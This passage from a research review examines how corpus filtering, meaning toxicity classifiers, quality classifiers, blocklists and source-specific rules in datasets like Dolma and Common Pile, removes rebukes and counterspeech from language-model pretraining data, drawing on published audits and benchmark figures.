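The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes the closest thing to a measure of how many people endorse a text. Its pipeline counts the crawls a document appears in, as a sign of longevity, and the different domains it appears on, as a sign of breadth. A similar count for passages could separate a rebuke that appears on a thousand sites from one that a single forum repeats. But it still wouldn't distinguish agreement from copying, since a default notice that comes with forum software can appear on thousands of domains even though one programmer wrote it.

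## Controlled tests: how toxicity classifiers score rebukes

Unlike deduplication, toxicity classifiers are designed to assess tone. Researchers have tested them on short texts that people had labelled as harmful or harmless. In most of these tests, the closest thing to a rebuke is counterspeech, which classifiers remove for two reasons. They may treat a quoted insult as the writer's own, or they may correctly detect that the writer is being rude.

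### From labelled comments to a score

The best-known training data comes from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API. *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (van Aken, Risch and colleagues, 2018) describes 223,549 comments that Jigsaw published from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles and each other's conduct. Human raters marked 21,384 of them (9.6%) as toxic. Jigsaw also based a public competition on about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting system for news sites.

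Talk pages contain a good deal of sanction text. Van Aken and colleagues include this warning among their sample comments: "If you continue to vandalize Wikipedia, you will be blocked from editing." Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude (or disrespectful, or unreasonable) and likely to make people leave. The warning isn't rude, so it shouldn't count as toxic. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that the instructions for raters required only one of these conditions. Raters could therefore label a calm threat of a ban as toxic for its likely effect, and a scolding as toxic for its rudeness, even if the target stayed and apologised. Neither the definition nor the instructions took into account whether the target had broken a rule.

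The likely effect also depends on the reader. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. A scolding on the radio forum might drive away the newcomer but keep the regulars interested.

Training adjusts the model until its scores match the raters' labels as closely as possible. The model then gives any text a score between 0 and 1, and the user picks a threshold for flagging text. Van Aken and colleagues chose the threshold for each label that gave the best F1 on their training data. Their best system had an average precision of 0.74 across the labels, so roughly a quarter of its flags disagreed with the raters' labels.

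Researchers who use Perspective often choose 0.7, but a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that a comment has a 70% chance of being toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a sample in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose the score were an accurate probability for that sample, so that 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3. In a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the odds for the same comment are

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.12,

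which is a probability of about 11%. Nearly nine in ten comments right at the threshold would then be harmless, though comments with much higher scores would be toxic more often.

Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation doesn't mention. If a pipeline submitted a whole forum thread, Perspective would score only the opening post and perhaps a reply or two, so a furious rebuke further down would not affect the score. If the pipeline instead split the thread into pieces and used the highest score, that one rebuke could cause the whole thread to be removed.

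The same threshold can also give different results in different years, because Jigsaw retrained the model without assigning version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues describe a rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings for testing language models, in which 49% fewer prompts exceeded the toxicity threshold with the later version. A retention rate for rebukes measured with one version of Perspective might therefore be badly wrong for a corpus filtered with another.

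### Counterspeech in HateCheck

For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate to find out what hate speech detectors get wrong. Several worried about counterspeech. One described people quoting an abuser to call him out and the moderation system picking up the quotation.

The researchers then wrote thousands of short test sentences, mostly from templates with a blank for a group's name. Some counterspeech sentences quote hate, as in "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful". Others refer to it without quotation marks, as in "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". Five annotators judged each sentence, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones, leaving 3,728. The annotators agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93), far more than on the real replies that Hickey and colleagues studied,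 so these sentences are much easier for people to label than real forum comments.

The table shows how often four systems flagged the sentences as hateful. Two are versions of BERT, an early language model, each fine-tuned on a different collection of tweets. The other two are Perspective and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool.

| System | Counterspeech that quotes hate | Counterspeech that refers to hate | Actual hate |
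|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first collection | 73.4% | 70.9% | 75.5% |
| BERT, second collection | 67.1% | 70.2% | 65.5% |
| Perspective | 84.4% | 81.6% | 89.5% |
| SiftNinja | 20.2% | 20.6% | 9.0% |

No system flagged counterspeech much less often than hate, and SiftNinja flagged counterspeech about twice as often as hate. SiftNinja left most counterspeech unflagged only because it flagged little text of any kind.

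A filter using these Perspective settings would have kept 53 of the 314 counterspeech sentences (17%) and 84% of neutral sentences that name a group, such as "I live with two [group]". Counterspeech would have survived at about 0.2 times the rate of the neutral sentences. In the worked example about bumping, a ratio below about 0.29 was enough to make the evidence count against a norm that really existed. But the researchers designed the test to expose weaknesses, so the ratio for natural text is probably higher.

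The systems are also old. The researchers tested Perspective in December 2020, using its "identity attack" score, with a threshold of 0.5, instead of its general toxicity score. A rebuke such as "You make me sick", said to one person, is abusive, but HateCheck counts it as non-hateful because it doesn't attack a group. Perspective's identity attack score stayed below the threshold for 85% of such sentences. A hate speech filter would therefore keep most scoldings about bumped threads, however rude, but a toxicity filter might remove them.

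### Using a phrase and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. A forum member who writes "you're an idiot" uses the insult, while one who writes "don't call people idiots" only mentions it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can tell the difference. They note that an earlier error analysis by van Aken and colleagues found mentions of toxic phrases among the false positives. Their example is a comment whose writer reports having deleted an insulting remark about a group. On a forum, such a comment might be the only surviving record of a moderator's action.

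The researchers took pairs of texts from existing datasets, matching hateful statements or misinformation, mainly about vaccines, with replies that opposed them. Experts had written the replies to hate speech. The longest phrase a reply shared with the statement, such as "Jews are born greedy", averaged only 3.4 words, but a classifier could react to those words and miss the denial around them.

Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech, with a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. GPT-4 flagged 9% when the researchers asked it to detect hate speech. Perspective also missed 37% of the actual hate speech, compared with 20% for GPT-4, so it flagged more replies without catching more hate.

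Perspective did much better here than in HateCheck, with its identity attack score flagging 21% of these replies, compared with 83% of the HateCheck counterspeech. The experts' replies may be easier to classify because they surround the hateful phrase with more explanation, or the model may have improved between the tests. Either way, the removal rate for counterspeech depends heavily on its phrasing.

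Confusion between use and mention seems to explain many of the remaining errors. Gligorić and colleagues also asked the models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful phrase. GPT-4 labeled 15.8% of the replies it got wrong on this question as hate or misinformation, compared with 4.5% of those it got right. This is a correlation, and some replies may be harder to classify in every respect.

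Quotation marks seemed to make GPT-4 more likely to flag a reply, though they ought to make it less likely. It flagged 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained them and 10% of those that didn't. The gap was similar for replies to hate speech, but the percentages imply that only about seven of those had quotation marks. The researchers suggest that people quote directly when the original wording is especially harsh, so replies with quotation marks contain harsher words.

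The error rate also varied with the group under attack. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies defending Jews and 1.2% of those defending women. A filter with this bias would make the norm against antisemitism look less well enforced than the norm against misogyny, even if people objected to both equally often.

On misinformation, GPT-4 made fewer mistakes with replies that contained blunt words such as "lies" and "fake" than with those that contained "please" and "correct". The topic may explain part of this difference, because the mistakes also clustered around vaccine terms. But a misinformation filter could well remove a polite correction and keep an accusation of lying, whereas a toxicity filter would tend to do the reverse.

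Gligorić and colleagues then gave GPT-4 a prompt that defined use and mention, explained that mentioning a hateful phrase doesn't make a text hateful, gave examples, and asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. False alarms on replies to hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate that GPT-4 caught fell only from 80% to 78%. For misinformation, false alarms fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. Classifiers can therefore avoid most of these mistakes while missing only slightly more hate, at least on texts like these.

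For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. They concluded that the services over-moderate counterspeech. On HateXplain, a collection of short posts, the services flagged between 41% and 77% of the harmless texts. Counterspeech is only one kind of harmless text, so these percentages aren't removal rates for rebukes.

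On Civil Comments, Perspective flagged 3.3% of the harmless comments, the lowest rate of the five. But Jigsaw had supplied the labels for that dataset. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* argues that agreement with such labels mostly shows that the tool follows Jigsaw's rating scheme. If raters marked justified scoldings as toxic, a classifier that flags them is counted as correct.

### Rebukes that really are rude

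Better classifiers would stop flagging a polite reply that quotes a slur, but they would still correctly flag "Learn to read, idiot", where the insult is the writer's own. Replies that are themselves insulting seem to be the larger problem in hate subreddits, since the toxicity of counterspeech there barely changed when Hickey and colleagues removed block quotations and common slurs.

Suppose a forum's archive contains 100 rebukes. Fifty are calm, 20 are polite but quote something offensive, and 30 are rude. An old classifier removes half of the polite rebukes with quotations and 70% of the rude ones, or 10 + 21 = 31 in total. A perfect rudeness detector removes all 30 rude rebukes and nothing else. The totals are almost the same, but the old classifier leaves nine rude rebukes in the archive. If members enforced the ban on bumping threads only through rude rebukes, the perfect detector would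 remove every sign of the ban.

Error rates can't reveal this loss, because removing a rude rebuke counts as a success. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fans of romance games aimed at women, reports a check of posts that its classifiers had labelled toxic. Only 2% of the sample from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and 4% of the sample from Reddit were benign, and the disagreements mainly involved counterspeech, sarcasm and ambiguous references. Current systems may therefore make few mistakes about counterspeech in absolute terms, but the 96% to 98% of posts correctly labelled toxic could still include many fans telling each other off.

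To keep rude rebukes, corpus builders would have to change what the classifier looks for, not just give it more training data. For example, they could ask raters to label unprovoked abuse instead of rudeness. They would then have to accept that some heated scoldings would stay in the corpus and that the model would learn from them.

### Scoring a reply with the post it answers

Raters could judge provocation only if they saw what came before, and the tests above leave that out. HateCheck excludes anything that needs a conversation to interpret, and Gligorić and colleagues had the models classify each reply separately from the statement it opposed. Perspective takes a single text with no information about the speaker, the target or the conversation, so it gives "Do you really think they're all criminals?" the same score whether the speaker is challenging a racist or inviting one to say more.

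*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* cites Yu and colleagues (2022) to support the claim that such information makes it possible to separate counterspeech from the attacks it resembles. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (2023) found similar difficulties in software discussions. With the best settings the researchers tried, only 49% of the comments ChatGPT flagged were toxic according to the human labels. Some of the comments it misjudged could be read as retaliation for an earlier toxic comment. The researchers also found 46 errors in the human labels, so the model's real precision may differ from 49%.

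Context can also raise the toxicity score of a rebuke that should score low. "Nice one, that's twice today" looks friendly unless the reader knows that a newcomer has just bumped his thread again. A classifier that took the thread into account would be more likely to detect the sarcasm and remove the rebuke.

How a pipeline supplies the context also matters. If it scores the post and the reply as one text, a mild objection could be discarded along with the hateful post it answers, as can happen when whole threads are filtered. Scoring only the reply, with the post as background, would avoid this. But such a system would still rate the regular's scolding as rude, and the newcomer's breach would excuse it only if the definition of toxicity exempted warranted criticism.

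### After Perspective

Jigsaw will run Perspective only until 31 December 2026 and will not help users migrate directly to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues reviewed 241 papers and found 29 that used Perspective to filter training data. They name Google and DeepMind among the organisations that reported filtering pretraining corpora with it.

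The closure will make those corpora harder to audit, and the text already filtered out of them will stay missing. Until the end of the year, a researcher can collect a sample of labelled rebukes and measure how many a Perspective filter would remove. Afterwards, the main public record will be an archive of scores that Hartmann and colleagues released for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive would help only if some of those texts were rebukes that someone could identify and label.

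Several other tools can do the same job, though none is an exact replacement. Detoxify, a popular open model, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it reflects that data's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it may score swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model can change while its name stays the same, which would repeat the problem of Perspective's silent updates.

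In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) designed a filter specifically for web pages in pretraining corpora. They wrote a long prompt for GPT-4o to label 3 million pages, then trained a smaller model, HarmFormer, on a selection of the labeled pages. The labels separate toxic pages, which promote harm, from topical pages, which only discuss it. Criticism of violent ideologies and educational material against hate count as topical, so someone building a corpus can keep them.

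The five kinds of harm HarmFormer covers are hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. Plain rudeness isn't one of them, so "Read the pinned post before you waste everyone's evening" should pass if the filter works as intended, though it might not under Jigsaw's definition. But HarmFormer still confuses mention with use. Most of its false positives were whole pages that reported hateful statements without endorsing them.

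The newer tools also flag more harmless text than Perspective does. Mendu and colleagues compared several tools on a public OpenAI test set of 522 toxic and 1,158 harmless texts. The last column of the table is calculated from the published precision and recall. For example, Perspective's recall of 0.55 means it correctly flagged 287 toxic texts, and its precision of 0.82 means it also flagged about 63 of the harmless texts, or 5%.

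| Tool | Precision | Recall | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.82 | 0.55 | 5% |
| GPT-4o with the new prompt | 0.72 | 0.91 | 16% |
| HarmFormer | 0.64 | 0.84 | 21% |
| Llama Guard | 0.56 | 0.81 | 29% |

Part of the difference comes from the thresholds, since a lower threshold would let Perspective catch more toxic text but also make it flag more harmless text. The figures also don't show how many of the harmless texts were rebukes. Still, a corpus builder who replaces Perspective with one of these tools would catch far more toxic text but could lose more harmless text, including some rebukes.

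Llama Guard, an open model from Meta, and Google's similar ShieldGemma let the user write the definition of harmful text into the prompt. A corpus builder could tell the model not to flag criticism of someone who has broken a community's rules, even when it is rude. The model would need to see enough of the thread to recognise such criticism, and the exception might also let through harassment from people who claim to be punishing their targets.

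## Corpus audits: what filters removed from web data

Corpus audits run filters on ordinary web pages instead of the sentences researchers chose or wrote for the classifier tests. Comparing the text before and after shows how much each filtering step removes in practice. No audit appears to label rebukes or corrections, so the closest evidence comes from audits that track comment pages, informal writing or sentences about people, all of which are imperfect guides to how filters treat rebukes or corrections.

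### Informal writing under heuristic rules and blocklists

Heuristic rules remove most of the text before any classifier runs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a reproduction of RefinedWeb's rules kept 13% of the tokens in a large pool of web data. If the rules removed informal writing at a higher rate than average, they probably removed rebukes at a higher rate too.

The Gopher rules seem to remove blogs less often than most other kinds of site. *AboutMe* collected 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their creator and used the wording of those pages to sort the sites into 50 topics. It then ran ten filters on one other page picked at random from each site. The Gopher rules removed 19% of the pages in a cluster typified by the words "blog" and "like", which tied for the lowest rate of any topic, and 47% in a cluster of fashion sites. Across world regions,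 the rates ranged from 26% to 31%.

Bloggers write in paragraphs, whereas many of the heavily filtered pages list product names and specifications. This fits the six-comment thread, in which most of the full sentences passed the rules. But a blog's owner writes most of its text, so the result may not apply to forum pages full of usernames, dates and three-word replies.

Blocklists disproportionately remove long pages, as expected from the arithmetic for forum threads. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version of C4 without the blocklist step, which has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, compared with 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens in the standard version. The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged roughly 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for the pages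 that remained.

The removed pages probably include both long discussion threads and long pornographic stories, and the totals don't separate them. Dodge and colleagues also found that the list disproportionately removed documents in African American English and text about LGBTQ identities. A word list can therefore remove one community's way of writing more often than another's, regardless of topic.

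### Comment pages before and after quality filtering

Quality classifiers filter the pages that remain after the earlier steps. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats to see how these classifiers change the mix of pages. They had language models label a sample of pages, then trained a much smaller model on those labels and used it to label the whole corpus.

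One format covers both comment sections and discussion forums, which the researchers merged because the language models had trouble telling them apart. Question-and-answer forums such as Stack Exchange have their own format.

The researchers then selected about 30 billion tokens from the corpus with each of two quality classifiers, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fastText. In both cases they took the highest-scoring pages until they had enough text, so each selection kept 15% of the corpus. If a format's share of the corpus is c before selection and q afterwards, the fraction of its text that survives is

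0.15 × q / c.

Comment pages made up 8.3% of the corpus, 4.4% of the FineWeb-Edu selection and 12.4% of the DCLM selection. FineWeb-Edu therefore kept about 8% of the comment text and DCLM about 22%. The table gives the same calculation for other formats. The published shares are rounded, so the results for small formats are approximate.

| Format | Share of corpus | Share after FineWeb-Edu | Share after DCLM | Text kept by FineWeb-Edu | Text kept by DCLM |
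|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 8% | 22% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 23% | 49% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 11% | 17% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 11% | 7% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2% | 9% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 63% | 29% |
| Legal notices | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 5% | 3% |
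| All text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 15% |

Filtering the same corpus with DCLM instead of FineWeb-Edu would leave nearly three times as much comment text, about 3.7 billion tokens instead of 1.3 billion. Quality filters therefore differ in their effect on conversation, since FineWeb-Edu removes it while DCLM increases its share.

FineWeb-Edu kept only about 2% of user reviews, which contain a good deal of public criticism, such as complaints about rude waiters and builders who never came back. Both classifiers also removed most legal notices, a format that includes terms of service. Legal notices state rules without showing a breach, and they are one of the polite sources that might otherwise make up for missing rebukes.

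Each page has a single label for its most prominent format, so a long news article with 20 comments underneath counts as a news article. DCLM kept or removed any comments together with the article, and it kept only about 7% of news articles. It may therefore not have favored readers' comments on the news as it did comment pages.

The labels contain some errors. Where the larger language model was confident about a page's format, the smaller one agreed with it 92% of the time on average, and 80% in the worst category. If the errors are random, they make the formats look more alike than they are, and the true gap between the two classifiers may be slightly wider than the table shows.

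### Why the two classifiers disagree

Penedo and colleagues used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to select the educational subset they released. The classifier's builders prompted Llama 3 70B, an open language model, to rate web pages for educational value, then trained a model with 110 million parameters to predict the ratings. A thread about how to behave on a radio forum teaches something, but hardly anyone would use it in a lesson, so it would presumably score much lower than an encyclopedia article on capacitors.

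The DCLM classifier is simpler. It scores a page by how closely its single words and pairs of neighbouring words resemble those in a reference collection, which consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The classifier's full name also includes "ELI5", after Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Both sources contain questions answered in ordinary language.

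This probably explains why the share of question-and-answer forums more than tripled under DCLM. Forum members address each other as "you", describe a problem and suggest what to try next. FineWeb-Edu also increased the forums' share, by half, perhaps because many of their answers explain technical subjects.

Neither reference standard contains much scolding. GPT-4 rarely rebukes users, so the word pairs in a rebuke probably resemble the reference text less than those in a helpful answer. In the invented thread, "The hum is probably a dried-out filter capacitor" reads like a chatbot's reply, unlike "Read the FAQ." But the classifier scores the page as a whole, so a long, helpful explanation could raise the score enough to keep the entire thread, including the ruder comments.

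### What the share of comment pages can hide

More comment pages do not guarantee more rebukes, because the classifier also chooses among comment pages. To test how much this choice affects benchmark scores, Wettig and colleagues reproduced each classifier's mix of topics and formats but drew the pages within each category at random. The mix alone recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain over unfiltered text but only 35% of DCLM's, so most of DCLM's gain depended on which pages the classifier chose within each category.

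Suppose the comment pages that DCLM selects contain rebukes at d times the rate of comment pages in general. DCLM then keeps 22.4% × d of all rebukes on comment pages. If d is below about 0.67, it keeps rebukes at a lower rate than the 15% average for all text, even though it increases the share of comment pages. For FineWeb-Edu, d would have to be 1.9 to reach 15%, which seems unlikely.

For either classifier, removal is selective relative to other comments from similar threads whenever d is below 1. Nobody has measured d, so the audit provides good evidence about the loss of comment pages but almost none about selective removal within them.

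The filters' effects vary by topic as well as format. Under FineWeb-Edu, pages about social life, including discussions of family, friends and relationships, fell from 4.8% of the corpus to 1.3%, while science and technology rose from 4.1% to 15.8%. If the effects of topic and format multiply, FineWeb-Edu keeps about 2% of the comment text about social life and 31% of the comment text about science. DCLM would keep about 21% of the comment text about social life.

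The multiplication gives only a rough estimate, although Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format were nearly independent in the corpus. If the estimate is even roughly right, FineWeb-Edu contains far more examples of scientists correcting each other than of friends doing so. A model trained on it could then learn some communities' norms well and others' badly, much as a toxicity filter could exaggerate the difference between the norms of a polite forum and those of a rude one.

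One benchmark in the study, Social IQa, comes close to this subject because it consists of questions about everyday social situations. A model trained on a random sample of the corpus scored 49.9, while FineWeb-Edu scored 47.9 and DCLM scored 50.7. The scores follow the same order as the amount of comment text in each dataset. FineWeb-Edu scored lower than the random sample even though its average across nine benchmarks was 2.6 points higher.

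However, another selection in the same study does not fit this pattern. It had more comment pages than FineWeb-Edu (6.2% versus 4.4%) but scored lower, at 47.4. The models were also small (about 1.4 billion parameters), the differences are only a few points, and Social IQa tests knowledge of how people react in everyday situations, not of which behaviours they hold each other to. Its scores therefore provide little evidence either way.

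The audit also starts late in the pipeline. The corpus builders had already extracted the text with Resiliparse, which drops some comments, then applied RefinedWeb's rules and deleted repeated text. The rules and deduplication cut 1.64 trillion tokens to 200 billion. The 8.3% is the share of comment pages in the 12% of text that survived, and their share before those two steps is unknown. Selection by either classifier leaves less than 2% of the extracted text.

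Builders can set the mix of formats themselves instead of accepting a classifier's. In another experiment, Wettig and colleagues fixed the proportions of topics and formats first and then applied the classifier separately within each category, so comment pages were compared only with other comment pages on the same topic. They chose the proportions by training 512 very small models on different mixes and predicting which mix would do best on two benchmarks. The chosen mix, which had 6.2% comment pages, raised FineWeb-Edu's average score from 54.2 to 56.2.

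The best share of comment pages was 8.7% for MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and 4.8% for HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday events. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can tell a norm from a mere regularity, so tuning the mix to them would preserve sanction text only by accident.

### Toxicity filters and quality filters on the same sentences

The comment shares show nothing about toxicity filters. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier first surveyed 55 technical reports on language models to find out how builders tried to keep harmful text out of their training data. They found eight approaches:

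- using only trusted sources, such as Wikipedia
- selecting web pages by a signal such as Reddit votes
- scoring pages by similarity to high-quality text
- running toxicity classifiers
- applying word lists and other rules
- blocking web addresses
- involving people in the selection
- citing an internal safety policy

Newer reports tended to disclose less. The survey found no mention of such filtering in the reports for Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, among others. The companies may still have filtered their data, but outsiders can't audit undisclosed filters. The published audits therefore cover open pipelines and may miss what the largest commercial developers do.

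Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on English pages from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They took five samples of about 103,000 documents and looked for mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They divided these people into four groups by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin, then calculated the share of text mentioning each group that each filter would remove. The table gives the lowest and highest removal rates among the four groups.

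| Filter | Removal rate |
|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 1.6–4.2% |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 0.4–0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11–0.13% |
| Jigsaw-trained classifier used for Dolma | 0.3–0.9% |
| profanity-check, an open classifier | 0.21–0.89% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 11.2–17.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 33.1–44.6% |

The last two filters are quality classifiers, and they removed far more than the other five. Corpus builders have used similar classifiers on real corpora. *Data Caricatures* lists one for Wikipedia-like text in the RedPajama corpus and another in the Pile that separates high-quality sources from ordinary web pages.

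The low toxicity rates don't apply to rebukes, because a typical sentence about an actor or politician is far less likely to be hostile than a reply to someone who has broken a rule. In tests by Gligorić and colleagues, Perspective flagged 20% of replies that opposed hate speech. A filter can therefore remove one in five heated objections while removing only one in a thousand sentences about famous people.

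The low rates also depend on removing only the flagged sentences. Deleting every page that contains one could remove many times more text, as with word lists and long threads.

The filters also differed in which sentences they flagged. Perspective flagged 459, the Jigsaw-trained classifier 2,649 and profanity-check 2,155. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences Perspective flagged, but only 36% of those the Jigsaw-trained classifier flagged. If the filters differ as much on rebukes, two corpora with similar overall toxicity filtering could lose different norms.

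Much of what the C4 list removed was sexual content. Its five most frequent matches are "sex", "porn", "nude" and two words that double as insults. Among Western women, the occupation that the toxicity filters removed most often was pornographic actor. The list's highest figure, 4.2% for Western women, therefore reflects pornography more than angry criticism.

Both quality classifiers kept a larger share of the sentences that a toxicity filter had flagged than of all sentences. The classifier based on pages linked from Reddit kept 69.3% of flagged sentences and 55% of all sentences, a ratio of 1.26. The Wikipedia classifier kept 90.5% and 85%, a ratio of 1.06. The running text gives 93.5% instead of 90.5%, but the figure here follows the published table.

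This counts against the idea that quality classifiers remove text because it is heated, but many of the flagged sentences were not heated. The most frequent matches for the Hatebase list included "married to" and "slave", a word that appears in any history of slavery. The sample also contained only sentences about people notable enough for Wikidata. Most of those sentences probably come from news articles and biographies, which resemble Wikipedia far more than an argument between forum members does.

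### What human readers would keep

A removal rate doesn't show whether the filter was right to remove the text. To check this, Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of the same 500 sentences about gender or regional origin. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged.

The 500 sentences were not a random sample of filtered text. The researchers also ran three guardrail models, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content, and deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. This could change the share of flagged sentences that readers would keep. In an invented example, readers would keep 95% of the sentences that only the filters flag and 60% of those that the guardrails flag too. If sentences flagged only by the filters made up 80% of the flagged sentences in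 the sample but 40% of those on the web, readers would keep 88% of the flagged sentences in the sample but 74% of those on the web.

The question may also have encouraged the students to keep sentences. They chose whether to remove each one and could also describe the harm of keeping it and the harm of removing it. Jigsaw's raters only had to judge whether a comment was rude or likely to make people leave, so they had no reason to think about what a corpus would lose. The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

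The most common reason for keeping a sentence, counted 76 times, was that it contained practical information. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a description of how doctors examine a wart, and a student objected that removing it would deprive people with warts of health information. Preserving a political viewpoint came next, with 54 sentences. The main reasons for removal were the sexual commodification of sex workers, invitations to risky behaviour and racial objectification, while hate speech and discrimination accounted for only 14 sentences.

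The researchers did not code for rebukes, so the 88.5% doesn't measure the share of rebukes that were wrongly removed. A reader might keep "We ask people not to bump because it pushes older questions off the front page" because it gives practical information, but wouldn't have that reason to keep "Learn to read, idiot" when it appears alone.

An audit of rebukes could use the annotated corpus that Wettig and colleagues released, in which they labelled every page by format and scored it with both quality classifiers. A researcher could take a sample of comment pages, mark which threads contain a rebuke, and compare their scores with those of similar threads that don't. If FineWeb-Edu kept 8% of the threads without rebukes and 6% of those with them, about 2,500 threads of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

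Finding 2,500 threads with rebukes would take more work than marking them, because most threads probably contain none. A language model could pick out likely threads for people to check, much as Hickey and colleagues used one to find counterspeech.

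## Source inventories: which corpora keep sanction text

Filters can only remove text that a builder has collected. Besides web pages, builders collect sources such as Reddit, Wikipedia and court records, and clean each by its own rules. Papers and data cards for open corpora usually give enough detail to check whether the breach and the response each survive, and whether they stay linked.

### Reddit

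Dolma has the best-documented Reddit collection. It contains about 377 million posts and comments from the Pushshift archive, dated December 2005 to March 2023, and makes up 3% of the corpus's tokens.

*Dolma* compares three ways of turning threads into documents. The first treats every post and comment as a separate document, the second joins the comments into a dialogue but leaves the opening post separate, and the third keeps the whole thread together. The corpus uses the first because of its benchmark scores. *Dolma* suggests that the artificial formatting needed to join the comments may have hurt the other two. If so, a cleaner layout might keep threads whole with little loss in benchmark scores, but nobody appears to have tested this.

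Dolma separates Reddit replies from their threads, which removes the context that prompted a rebuke, and its length rule usually removes the rebuke as well. Comments need at least 500 characters. The radio regular's rebuke about bumping has 129, and the calm explanation in the six-comment thread has 181. The surviving documents average about 190 words, so the remaining rebukes are mostly long ones, which are more likely to describe the breach or give reasons.

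Comments also need a score of at least three (upvotes minus downvotes). According to *Dolma*, low scores are more common deep in a thread and in emotionally charged exchanges. A rebuke is always at least one level below the text it answers, so the rule may remove rebukes more often than other comments. But members also upvote rebukes they agree with and downvote the offender, so the rule favours criticism that the community accepts. It may remove a widely disliked rude comment but keep the popular reply to it.

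Opening posts need only 400 characters and have no vote minimum, so a breach there is more likely to be kept. However, the builders discarded anything that moderators had removed or users had deleted, which probably includes many of the clearest breaches. They also excluded 26,123 subreddits that were banned or contained a lot of sexual or other adult material. This would have removed any counterspeech in banned hate subreddits along with the hate speech it answered.

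Dolma's toxicity filter works sentence by sentence, so it can cut the insult that opens a long rebuke and keep the explanation of the rule that follows. In the Reddit data, the builders deleted whole comments that contained private information instead of masking the details. If someone posts a stranger's phone number and another member objects, this removes the first comment but may leave the objection.

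Newer threads are harder to obtain. Reddit cut off Pushshift's general access in 2023, and in 2024 it licensed its content to Google and OpenAI and closed its site to most other crawlers through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open multilingual models, reports applying such restrictions retroactively. The models' builders checked the robots.txt files of up to two million domains in January 2025 and deleted blocked content from all their web data back to 2013. This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of those in other languages, probably including any Reddit threads in the older crawls, regardless of tone.

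OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, the successors to the first models trained on Dolma, don't use its Reddit collection for pretraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists seven sources for OLMo 2, including five parts of a later Dolma version but not Reddit. The source list for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, doesn't include Reddit either. Midtraining, a later stage with smaller and more selective datasets, does include a synthetic Reddit collection that *Olmo 3* calls "Reddit To Flashcards". Flashcards can teach facts from a thread but are unlikely to preserve an argument about how to behave in it.

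### Wikipedia articles and talk pages

Many corpora include Wikipedia's articles but not its talk pages, where editors argue and tell each other off. Dolma's Wikipedia text, for example, was extracted with WikiExtractor, a program that keeps only article pages by default. The articles still describe sanctions against public figures, such as a minister who had to resign for misusing expenses.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text whose Wikimedia data includes talk pages. The corpus uses the latest version of each page from eight English-language wikis, including Wikipedia, Wikinews and Wiktionary. Filtering reduced about 64 million pages to 16.3 million. The removed pages averaged at most 700 bytes, so most were probably redirects and other stubs, but a talk page with one brief reprimand could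 be just as short. The paper doesn't give separate counts for talk pages.

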